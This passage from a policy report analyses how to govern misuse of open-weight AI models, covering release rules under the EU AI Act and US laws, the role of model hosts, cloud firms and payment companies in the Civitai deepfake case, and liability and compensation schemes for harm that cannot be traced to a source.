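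Özcan and colleagues propose making staged release a general rule, with developers releasing a model more openly the safer they can show it to be. They point out that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If one developer holds back its weights for six months and a competitor publishes an equally capable model after two, defenders gain only two months to prepare.

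### What the law requires of developers and modifiers

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, above which any model that can generate text, images or video counts as a general-purpose model and its developer has lighter duties. Developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk level are exempt from some of the documentation. According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary code that accompanies the Act emphasises safeguards and documentation before release because developers can't easily monitor open-weight models afterwards.

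Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model. Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which comes to about 7 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is then about 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on a million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about one five-millionth of the threshold.

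Gomes calls this a blind spot, because removing a model's safeguards takes hardly any computing power. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because a threshold low enough to cover people who remove safeguards would also cover almost everyone else who fine-tunes a model, such as someone who wants help drafting Norwegian contracts.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Neither change affects a hobbyist who fine-tunes a small model at home.

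### Models from abroad

If a country restricts its own developers, deployers may switch to foreign models, much as farmers switch to manure when fertiliser is taxed. The most widely copied open models already come from China. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. They called this a security risk and said that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended banning the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models as an alternative.

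The government could enforce such a ban on contractors, because it knows who they are and can inspect their systems. The ban wouldn't stop a swindler from running a Chinese model on a laptop. More American open models would reduce dependence on China but not misuse, because they would also give deployers more models to choose from.

In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Open-source exports would qualify for simpler licences. The proposal could slow the supply of new models if officials applied it strictly, but it wouldn't affect existing copies.

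An effective limit on publishing new weights would therefore need agreement among the few countries whose companies can train leading models, a much smaller group than the world's deployers. Each country would be tempted to let its own companies publish while the others held back, because everybody would then use its models.

### The case against restricting release

Gomes argues that restrictions may push people to places where nobody can observe them. The evidence includes chip smuggling and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is weak support because an employer's ban on public AI services differs from a decision not to publish a model. The argument is stronger for models that are already public, because removing them from one well-known website would leave copies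 elsewhere.

Restrictions would also seriously harm legitimate users. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that users would depend on a few companies for an essential technology. With the weights, an outside researcher can look for hidden flaws that a closed developer might miss or conceal, and a hospital can adapt a model to its own patients without sending their records to anyone. Gomes adds that many poorer countries lack the hardware to train advanced models. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power, and only 39 countries have public cloud data centres. An open model may be the only kind that the other countries can control.

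Free speech is a further objection in the United States, where Congress has considered bills that would make it a crime to upload or download some open models. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation of anything, although researchers publish and study them. Even if weights count as speech, a court might allow a narrow restriction on a model that could help someone make a weapon but reject a general requirement to get a licence before publishing models.

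The AI Frontiers commentary argued that governments should restrict open models only when they have good evidence of serious risk. It said in August 2025 that even the best models gave criminals a negligible advantage. That claim is now much harder to defend for hacking, because closed models broke into AISI's hardened network in 2026 and open models have been only months behind closed ones on easier tests. The commentary did accept one control, requiring developers of the most advanced models to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute, and explain their decision to publish.

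A testing rule of this kind would cost far less than a ban and would apply to only a few companies. It suits the risks of hacking and biological weapons, where the first dangerous open models will probably be very large. It wouldn't help much with synthetic abuse imagery, because offenders can already make it with image models small enough to run at home.

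## Can model hosts, cloud firms and payment companies be the point of control?

People who make abuse imagery at home have to get an image model first, and a few websites list most of the harmful image models that researchers have found. Anyone who runs a paid app also needs servers and a way to collect money. The companies that provide these services can make harmful tools harder to find and buy, but they can't see what happens to a model after someone downloads it.

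### From a base model to a victim

Suppose a developer releases a general image model, and a hobbyist fine-tunes it to undress people in photographs. The result is usually an adapter, a small file that changes what the base model produces. The hobbyist uploads it to a model host, and a company builds it into a "nudification" app. A customer sees an ad for the app, pays $10, uploads a photograph of a colleague and posts the fake nude online.

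Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* suggests what developers, modifiers, model hosts, app makers and social media platforms could each do about such images. The table also includes advertising, cloud and payment firms, and its judgements are partly inferred.

| Step | Who controls it | What they can see | What they can stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
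| Base model | Developer | Training data | Use of explicit training images, before release |
| Modified model | Hobbyist | Their own examples and tests | Its creation or publication |
| Download | Model host | The file and its description | Further downloads from that site |
| App | App company | Prompts and images | Individual requests |
| Servers | Cloud firm | The customer's account, and sometimes prompts | The app, until it finds another supplier |
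| Advert | Search engines, app stores, social networks | The advert and the site behind it | Some new customers |
| Payment | Card networks and payment processors | The seller and the amount | Most of the app's income |
| Posting | Social media platform | The image | Its spread on that platform |

Someone with a suitable home computer can skip the app, the servers, the advert and the payment. They download the model from its host once, and no other company sees anything unless the user posts an image.

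### How concentrated the intermediaries are

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight model hosts for image models that advertised uses the hosts' own policies prohibit or restrict. It found 23,947, counting copies separately. Civitai listed 10,678 and CivArchive, an index that links to copies on other sites, listed 8,318, together 79% of the total. About 95% of the models were adapters, which modify a base model. Of those that named their base model, 79% used one of three families, so the people who modify models also depend on a few developers.

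CivArchive relies partly on Hugging Face for storage. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of its files to 424 Hugging Face accounts, so Hugging Face could remove many copies by acting against those accounts. But most of the harmful models on CivArchive would be unaffected, because only a quarter of them had a copy on Hugging Face.

Many of the models can also be used without downloading them. Runware, a company that runs image models on its own servers for other businesses, offered 3,928 of them. Runware resembles a point source, such as a factory pipe, because it could screen each model before offering it and check prompts and images as they pass through its servers. Runware doesn't publish usage figures, so the amount of harm these checks would prevent is unknown.

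Payments are concentrated too. Visa and Mastercard carry most card payments outside China, and small sellers tend to use the same few services. Of the 1,393 outside links that Wang and colleagues found in model descriptions, 43% led to sites such as Patreon and Ko-fi, where creators charge for access to their work. The pages for one group of 668 related models solicited orders through a shared Google form and listed 914 completed commissions.

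### What happened to Civitai

Civitai lets people share image models and generate images on its site. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that it had about 3 million registered users and 12–13 million visitors a month by November 2024. Users could offer rewards in the site's virtual currency for content they wanted. Of 4,847 such requests between October 2023 and January 2025, 323 asked for deepfakes, disproportionately of female celebrities. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 files on the site and found that 15% were adapters designed to imitate real people.

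OctoML, a computing supplier, was the first company to cut Civitai off. It received users' prompts and generated the images on Amazon's servers, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. In December 2023, after 404 Media reported that OctoML knew some of the images might count as child sexual abuse material, OctoML added safeguards and then ended the relationship, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*, but Civitai stayed in business.

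Payment firms had more effect. In April 2025, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, several fetishes and guns pointed at people. It also stopped creators earning money from images of real people and made those images harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributed the changes to pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for websites. Civitai still lost card payments on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai also banned all models of real people in May, citing both new laws and the payment firms.

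Civitai gave owners a short warning before it deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Hundreds of users organised on Discord to save copies, and some shared software that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there, under names such as "Test model". Users located them through a separate website that matched each deleted model to its new address. Many other users moved to TensorArt, another model host, which announced similar restrictions in July 2025 after pressure from payment firms.

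The 5,000 copies are about 10% of what Civitai deleted, but use may have fallen by much less than 90%. A small share of models accounts for nearly all downloads on Hugging Face. If the same was true on Civitai and users saved the most popular models first, the surviving 10% could have served most of the demand. The count of 5,000 also omits copies on private computers.

The April rules seem to have triggered copying too. Wang and colleagues found that 79% of the harmful models CivArchive added that month appeared on 24 April, the day after Civitai changed its policy. They interpret this sudden jump as a migration, though it could also be a single bulk copy by the archive. People kept adding harmful models to Civitai at almost the same rate, with 451 in April and 446 in May. As of May 2026, CivArchive still gave access to 997 harmful models that Civitai had removed.

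### Takedown laws

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to let victims request removal. A platform must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request or face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The removal rules cover sites and apps that mainly carry users' content and those that regularly publish such images.

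The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the platform rules on 19 May 2026 and opened a complaints website (FTC, 2026). It reminded 15 large companies of their duties and sent warning letters to 12 nudification services that seemed to have no removal process. In September it was still inviting victims to report platforms that ignored removal requests. So far, public enforcement of the rules appears to consist of letters and guidance, with no reported lawsuit. Separately, the Justice Department seized the web addresses of sites that had published deepfake nudes, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

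The Act's removal duty applies to images, so it gives a victim little help against the model that made them. If Civitai displayed a sample deepfake beside an adapter, the victim could have the sample removed within 48 hours. But the Act doesn't clearly require Civitai to delete the adapter, which could still be used to make many more images.

### Laws against supplying the tools

California's Assembly Bill 621, in force since January 2026, lets victims and public prosecutors sue businesses that knowingly help a deepfake pornography service operate. If a supplier is still serving a customer 30 days after receiving evidence that the customer runs an illegal service, the law presumes the supplier is responsible. A payment processor or cloud firm therefore doesn't have to search for such customers, but it can't ignore a well-documented complaint.

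The UK government introduced a bill in February 2025 to criminalise making, possessing or supplying AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse material. In December 2025 it announced plans to ban nudification tools as well. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had already used older rules to fine one nudification site £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check users' ages.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, according to *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, 2026). Providers also can't put an image generator on the EU market without adequate safeguards against such use, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is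 higher. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). That is too early to judge the ban, but it shows that such sites don't close simply because a law takes effect.

The EU ban leaves two gaps for open-weight models. It covers AI systems, and the Act treats a model as only one component of a system, so a host that only stores an adapter may not be covered. The Act's duties for users also don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, although national criminal law may still cover the images they make.

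Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" shows the legal risk of broad wording. From 1 August 2026, the state prohibited website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI, which runs the Grok image generator, sued, arguing that the law violates free speech. A federal appeals court put the law on hold in October while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemned nudification apps but called the law far too broad.

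### What hosts could document and track

A government could require model hosts to publish more about each model. Most models already have a model card, a page that describes what the model does and how well it performs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a card and 75% included some safety information, but only 21% had a policy on acceptable use. The more popular of these models were no better documented than the less popular ones.

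Even a clear policy may have little legal force. About 61% of the models had permissive open-source licences, which allow use for any purpose and so conflict with a separate policy that prohibits some uses. A user who never agreed to the policy may not be bound by it, and the developer can seldom tell whether anyone has broken it. Chae and colleagues propose licences written for open-weight models, standard use policies, and a "safety card" that lists the models a new model was derived from and describes how the new model behaved in tests.

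A safety card would help a law firm find out whether a fine-tuned model still refuses dangerous requests, but it wouldn't stop someone from uploading a deepfake adapter under a false name. Of the Hugging Face collections that stored CivArchive's files, 80% had no model card or an empty one. A host could refuse to publish files without a card, but uploaders could invent a harmless description.

Checking the file itself is more reliable. Civitai identified each model by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The website that helped users find deleted models could also search by hash. Hugging Face could have used a list of those hashes to find identical copies on its site, whatever their names. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share the hashes of models they have removed. This would stop people re-uploading unchanged files, but any change to a file gives it a new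 hash, so hosts would also need to compare the weights of similar models.

### Customer checks by cloud firms

Banks have to establish who their customers are, and governments could require the same of companies that rent out computing power. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud firms verify foreign customers' identities and report those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took roughly 60% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, so a rule covering only those three would reach much of the market. But smaller companies also rent out the chips that AI models need, and customers could avoid the checks by using one of them.

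An identity check doesn't show what a customer is doing. OctoML could see prompts because it generated the images itself, but a firm that rents out bare servers usually doesn't inspect what runs on them. Requiring inspection would expose fraudsters, but it would also expose the patient records a hospital keeps on a rented server. Identity checks are still useful after a crime, because police can ask who rented the server.

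The checks work best for the largest models, since an attacker would probably have to rent hardware to run a model the size of Kimi K3. They don't affect someone who runs a small image model on a gaming computer at home.

### Displacement, mistakes and costs

Removing models from a well-known site can reduce harm even when copies survive elsewhere. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate may give up if a search no longer leads to an easy tool, though a committed offender will join a Discord group or use file-sharing software. Civitai had millions of visitors a month and the archiving group had hundreds of members, but many more people may have used the archive than built it. None of these studies measured whether people made fewer deepfakes after the ban.

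Displacement can also make harm harder to observe. On Civitai, researchers could count models of real people because the pages gave the people's names. On Hugging Face, the same files had meaningless names, and only people who knew about the separate index could find them. A regulator who counted models by name would have recorded a large fall, even though many of the models had only moved.

Hosts would also remove models that do no harm. Wang and colleagues used an AI classifier to sort models by their descriptions. In a sample they checked, about 12% of the harmful labels were wrong. Their definition of harm is also much wider than the law's. Models labelled as imitating real people or sexualising minors made up at most 9% of the total. Far more involved adult sexual content, which is often legal, or characters copied from cartoons and games. Developers can also abuse automatic filters.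 Some put politically sensitive Chinese phrases in their model descriptions so that strict hosts might delete unauthorised copies.

Payment firms have even wider discretion than hosts. When Civitai banned legal fiction about hypnosis, its users had no court to appeal to, and the card companies didn't have to show that the fiction had hurt anyone. Payment firms also haven't always applied their rules consistently. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that Stripe handled payments for sites that produced non-consensual porn while refusing to serve legal sex workers. California's approach offers more protection, because a supplier has to act only after receiving evidence, and a court can decide whether the supplier was right.

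The cost of compliance depends on the task. Five minutes of human review for each of the 2,500 models that users add to Hugging Face every day would take about 208 hours a day, or 26 full-time shifts. Comparing hashes with a shared list would cost almost nothing, even for a small host. Removal requests are harder for a site with two volunteers, because the 48-hour limit includes weekends and a single missed request could cost $53,088. Such a site might delete everything anyone complains about, or it might close, and its users might move to hosts that ignore the law.

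## Who can be made to pay when the source cannot be identified?

A victim who sues for compensation must usually prove that the defendant caused the harm. Courts and legislatures have relaxed this rule for some groups of identifiable defendants, such as drug makers and poultry companies. The same exceptions might apply to the few developers of popular base models, but they offer victims little help against thousands of anonymous deployers.

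### The ordinary rule and its exceptions

In a civil case, the victim has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Someone who finds a fake nude of herself online may be fairly sure that someone made it with an AI model, but if it came from an anonymous account and carries no watermark, she can't show who made it or which model they used.

Courts are reluctant to accept statistics as proof of who caused a harm. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts driver said that a bus had forced her off the road at night. Only one company had a franchise to run a bus line on that street, but the court ruled that this didn't prove the bus was the company's. Relying on the odds would also be unfair over many cases, because a company with 60% of a market would be the most likely source every time and would pay for all of the harm.

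Courts often relax the proof of causation when the ordinary rule would leave a whole category of deserving victims with nothing, as Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026). In a famous example, *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye, but he couldn't tell which of them had fired it. California's highest court required each hunter to prove that he hadn't caused the injury. Neither could, so both were held jointly and severally liable, which means that the victim could collect the full sum from either hunter, who could then try to recover a share from the other.

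Both hunters had been careless, and both were in court. But if one of 10,000 deployers made a fake image, the other 9,999 may have done nothing wrong, and the victim can't name most of them.

The US hazardous-waste law of 1980, known as Superfund, goes further because it can hold parties liable without proof that they were careless. The current owners of a contaminated site can be made to pay for the clean-up, and so can the owners at the time of the dumping, firms that arranged for the waste's disposal and some of its transporters. Any one of them may owe the whole cost unless there is a reasonable way to divide it.

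*Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009) shows how a court can divide cleanup costs using imperfect evidence. Two railways owned 19% of a contaminated site in California and had leased it out for 45% of the time the polluting business operated. The chemicals spilled on their land accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination. Multiplying these figures gives about 6%, which the trial judge raised to 9% to allow for error. The Supreme Court accepted this share and ruled that Shell, which had sold pesticide to the business, owed nothing. Shell knew that some pesticide would spill on delivery, but it had sold a useful product and hadn't intended to dispose of waste. A developer could similarly argue that it published a useful model and knew, but didn't intend, that some people would misuse it.

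### Public nuisance and the Oklahoma poultry case

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of a clean river. Governments can sue to stop one. In 2005, Oklahoma sued poultry companies, including Tyson Foods, over chicken waste that washed into the Illinois River, partly from farms upstream in Arkansas. In 2023, a federal judge found the companies liable.

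In 1981, the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Water Act replaced federal nuisance claims over water pollution. A judge later held that claims over runoff survive, because the 1981 ruling concerned point sources, which the Act regulates thoroughly. *Reviving Federal Common Law to Remedy Nonpoint Source Pollution* (Sakati, 2025) urges other courts to do the same, since companies upstream can otherwise rely on their own state's looser rules. *Breathing Life into the Dead Zone* (Szalay) had already proposed such claims against the farm runoff that kills marine life in the Gulf of Mexico. However, it cited an appeals court decision on federal nuisance law that the Supreme Court later reversed, so the theory remains open to challenge.

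Sakati concedes that nuisance claims are unlikely to work against many identical, scattered sources. They work better when the pollution is distinctive, the polluters are few or the watershed is small. Even in Oklahoma, the parties fought over how much damage to attribute to each company.

The case also shows how slow such suits can be. By July 2026 there had been two trials, and twelve appeals and cross-appeals were pending, the State of Oklahoma (2026) and the companies told the appeals court. That month, all six remaining companies agreed to pay $44 million (Wheeler and Pope, 2026, *Poultry companies agree to pay $44 million in Oklahoma's longtime pollution lawsuit*), although DTN's *Stay Advances $41M Poultry Settlement* (2026) gives a lower figure. The companies must pay into a relief fund only after the courts cancel the earlier judgment (Farm Policy News, 2026, *Oklahoma Reaches New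 Settlement with Poultry Companies in Decades Long Pollution Case*). On 19 November, *Federal judge stands by ruling in Oklahoma poultry pollution lawsuit* (Wheeler, 2026) reported that the judge had again refused to cancel it.

Oklahoma made the problem manageable by suing a few poultry companies instead of the many growers who raise chickens for them. A government could likewise sue the developers of base models instead of the deployers. But a poultry company has contracts with its growers and can change how they handle waste, while the developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who has a copy.

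### Dividing the bill by market share

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Years later, some of their daughters developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and few daughters could find out which company's pills their mothers had taken. California's highest court allowed a victim to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each company owed a part of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it hadn't made the pills in question.

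Market-share liability is attractive because its errors cancel over many cases. A company that sold 10% of the pills pays a tenth of each victim's damages, which comes to about the same total as paying in full the tenth of victims it injured. Some other states rejected the idea. New York adopted a version in 1989 that uses national market shares and holds a company liable even if it proves that it didn't make the pills a particular mother took.

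This example applies market shares to AI, using invented figures. Three base models, A, B and C, account for 60%, 30% and 10% of 100 million downloads. A victim of an untraceable deepfake loses 100,000. If each developer pays in proportion to its model's downloads, they owe 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000. But suppose C has hardly any safeguards, and its users make 28 deepfakes per million downloads, compared with 1 for A and 2 for B.

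| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of downloads | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Payment by downloads | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Deepfakes | 60 | 60 | 280 |
| Share of deepfakes | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Payment by risk | 15,000 | 15,000 | 70,000 |

Dividing the bill by downloads charges A four times its share of the harm and C a seventh of its share. It also gives C little reason to add safeguards. If all 400 victims sued, the total bill would be 40 million, and C would owe 4 million. Safeguards that reduced C's rate to 1 deepfake per million downloads would prevent 270 deepfakes, worth 27 million, but would save C only 2.7 million. If the safeguards cost 5 million, C would lose money by adding them. Farms that split the bill for pollution free-ride in the same way. Under payment by risk, C would save the full 27 million.

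To charge developers by risk, a court would need to know how often each model's users make deepfakes. It could estimate this from police records, but it would have to leave out deepfakes made without these models. If people made 20% of deepfakes with ordinary image editors, the three developers together should pay only 80,000 per victim.

American courts have mostly limited market-share liability to products as uniform as the drug DES. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people shot with untraced handguns tried to apply it to gun makers. New York's highest court refused, partly because guns aren't identical and the makers' sales practices created different levels of risk. Base models differ from one another at least as much as guns do, and as with guns, a criminal's act comes between the maker and the harm to the victim.

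How much the victim receives also depends on whether the developers can pay. If C's developer is a volunteer with no money, the victim receives 90,000 when shares are set by downloads but only 30,000 when they are set by risk. Joint and several liability would make the developers of A and B cover the rest, which protects the victim but makes the more careful developers pay the least careful one's share.

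### Should developers answer for modified copies?

Ramakrishnan compares negligence, under which a developer pays if it failed to take reasonable care, with strict liability, under which it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Ramakrishnan favours negligence, and one of the main reasons is that strict liability would make developers pay in too many cases. For example, a university might get a model from its developer and carelessly fine-tune it to diagnose rare diseases, leading to a patient receiving the wrong diagnosis. The university should probably pay, but it is hard to see why the developer should if it had no reason to distrust the university.

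Every developer of an open-weight model now knows that someone can fine-tune away its safeguards. But a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that the developer can't foresee every injury that might follow, and an insurer would struggle to price them. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have declined to hold makers of sound components strictly liable for defective products that other firms build with them, partly because of this difficulty.

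Developers of open-weight models choose to give up control of copies when they publish the weights, which answers any defence that they lacked control. Ramakrishnan points out that the rules of proof may even reward this choice. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, its logs can help a victim show that an attacker used the model. If the developer publishes the weights, there may be no such record, and the victim's case may fail. Strict liability does nothing to offset this reward, whereas under negligence the developer at least risks a finding that publishing was unreasonable.

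Courts are also wary of blaming a seller for a customer's crime. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers needn't check whether buyers have a driving licence. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that liability should apply only to specific applications, not to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan rejects a complete exemption for developers but leaves open how much they should owe for misuse.

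Strict liability could also discourage useful releases. An open model might earn its developer 5 million, give the public 100 million in benefits and enable 20 million in harm. Releasing it would benefit society by 85 million overall, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose 15 million by doing so, and would therefore keep the model private. Under a negligence rule, the developer would pay only if it had released the model without reasonable care.

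The law professor Gabriel Weil, who supports strict liability, replies that governments should subsidise AI work that benefits others. Ramakrishnan doubts that officials could target such subsidies well enough. Weil also argues that negligence law can't deal with dangerous behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because no reasonable precaution was available. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. In 2014, for instance, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug too dangerous for anyone to take.

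Negligence seems the better standard for modified copies, because developers differ greatly in the care they take before release. A court could ask whether a developer had removed explicit images from its training data or tested how easily fine-tuning defeats the safeguards. But the threat of a lawsuit may discourage such tests, since a bad result becomes evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that liability can't replace pre-release regulation.

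Negligence law also covers purely financial and emotional injuries only in narrow circumstances. Many victims of AI fraud and deepfakes suffer these injuries, so they could lose their cases even if they traced the model. Ramakrishnan proposes a wider duty for cases in which a model itself behaves like a wrongdoer, such as an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. This duty wouldn't clearly help when a person uses the model to commit the fraud.

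### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they needn't prove carelessness. The damage can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of private property or data. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it excludes most fraud.

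The Directive makes proof easier in complex cases. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, if the victim shows that the defect or the link is likely. But these rules don't identify the source of an anonymous image, and the victim still needs a particular product and a company to sue.

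Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model for free would probably qualify. A company that builds the hobbyist's model into a paid product is not exempt and is liable for the model's defects. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services. Some open-weight licences restrict how people may use the model, so models released under them may not count as open-source.

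Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it commercially takes on the maker's liability. The original maker can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. The developer of a base model would use this defense if somebody had removed the safeguards from a copy. The victim might answer that safeguards so easy to remove were defective from the start. Courts have not yet decided between these arguments.

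In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national law still governs these claims. Gomes observes that liability gives commercial firms a reason to take care but does not address non-commercial misuse, and the Directive's exemption is consistent with that.

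### Many small losses

Someone who loses $200 to bad AI advice won't hire a lawyer to recover it. A class action decides the claims of everyone in the same position in one case, so 10,000 such losses become a $2 million claim. That makes a lawsuit worthwhile if the claims have enough in common.

AI can make victims' claims more alike or less alike. If one flawed model replaces hundreds of human advisers, all of its victims can point to the same flaw, but if it gives each person different advice, a court may have to examine every conversation. Lawmakers can make class actions easier by placing liability on the developer, whose conduct is common to all the victims, or by penalising the supply of an unlawful tool without requiring proof of what it did to each person. When people modify open-weight models, the claims become less alike again, because the victims of a thousand modified copies may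 not share a flaw.

Class actions could also help when harm is visible only in a group. Suppose 10,000 people use a tax-advice service and 500 make costly mistakes, but only 300 would have done so without the service. The service caused about 200 of the mistakes, but nobody can tell which ones. The chance that it caused any one person's mistake is only 40%, so each of the 500 would lose an individual case. If a mistake costs $1,000, a court that treated them as a group could award $200,000, or $400 each.

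American courts have often resisted such reasoning. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that every class member must have suffered a concrete harm to recover damages in federal court. A class action also needs a defendant, so it can't help ten thousand people defrauded by someone who can't be traced.

### Punishing the innocent

Collective liability faces the moral objection that people should answer only for their own wrongs. The leading cases partly avoid it because the defendants had all behaved badly, even though the courts could not tell who had caused the injury. Both hunters in *Summers* fired carelessly, and every company in *Sindell* had sold a harmful drug. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would have a much stronger objection. The objection is also stronger against a punishment, which expresses blame, than against a payment that shares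 out a loss.

The economists Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson compared individual and group punishment in a 2007 article, *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty*. Group punishment saves the cost of finding the offender, but it also harms innocent people. It can therefore be the cheaper deterrent when a government knows which group an offender belongs to but identifying the person would be very costly.

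For example, suppose an offender gains 30, can pay at most 100, and has a 10% chance of being caught. The expected fine is at most 10, so the offence is worthwhile. If the government instead fines every member of the offender's group 40 whenever any member offends, the offender loses 10 overall.

This depends on the group being small. Suppose each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance of offending in a given year, however large the fine. In a group of ten, the other nine all behave in 99% of years, so a member who also behaves will almost always avoid the fine. In a group of 10,000, the others all behave in only about one year in 22,000, so everyone pays the fine nearly every year and nobody gains by behaving well. A separate fine for each offence would restore the incentive, but with about ten offences a year, each member would pay around 400 a year for other people's conduct.

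### Paying victims without finding the culprit

A compensation fund can pay victims without deciding who was to blame. The United States taxes each vaccine dose 75 cents for every disease it protects against, and uses the money to compensate people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that protecting manufacturers from lawsuits revived vaccine production. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau is a closer model for untraceable AI harm. It compensates victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers with money that motor insurers must contribute.

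The revised Product Liability Directive allows EU countries to set up funds to compensate people injured by defective products when no company can be held liable or the liable company is insolvent. The money should preferably not come from taxpayers. In the deepfake example, paying all 400 victims in full would cost 40 million a year. If AI companies had annual sales of 20 billion in the country, a 0.2% levy on those sales would cover it.

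Under compulsory insurance, an insurer normally pays only when its customer is legally liable, so a victim who can't identify the source would get nothing unless the insurers also financed a pool like the British one. Insurance also rarely covers deliberate crimes. Its advantage is that insurers can inspect their customers and charge careless ones more. The table applies these schemes to AI, and its judgements are inferences.

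| Scheme | Who pays | Does care improve? | Are victims of untraceable harm paid? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Developers or deployers proved careless | Yes, among firms that victims can find and sue | Rarely |
| Market-share liability | Developers, by downloads or risk | A little by downloads, much more by risk | Yes, if the developers have money |
| Levy-funded compensation | All AI companies that pay the levy | Hardly, unless safer companies pay less | Yes |
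| Compulsory insurance | Firms that must insure, through premiums | Yes, if premiums follow risk | Only with a shared pool |

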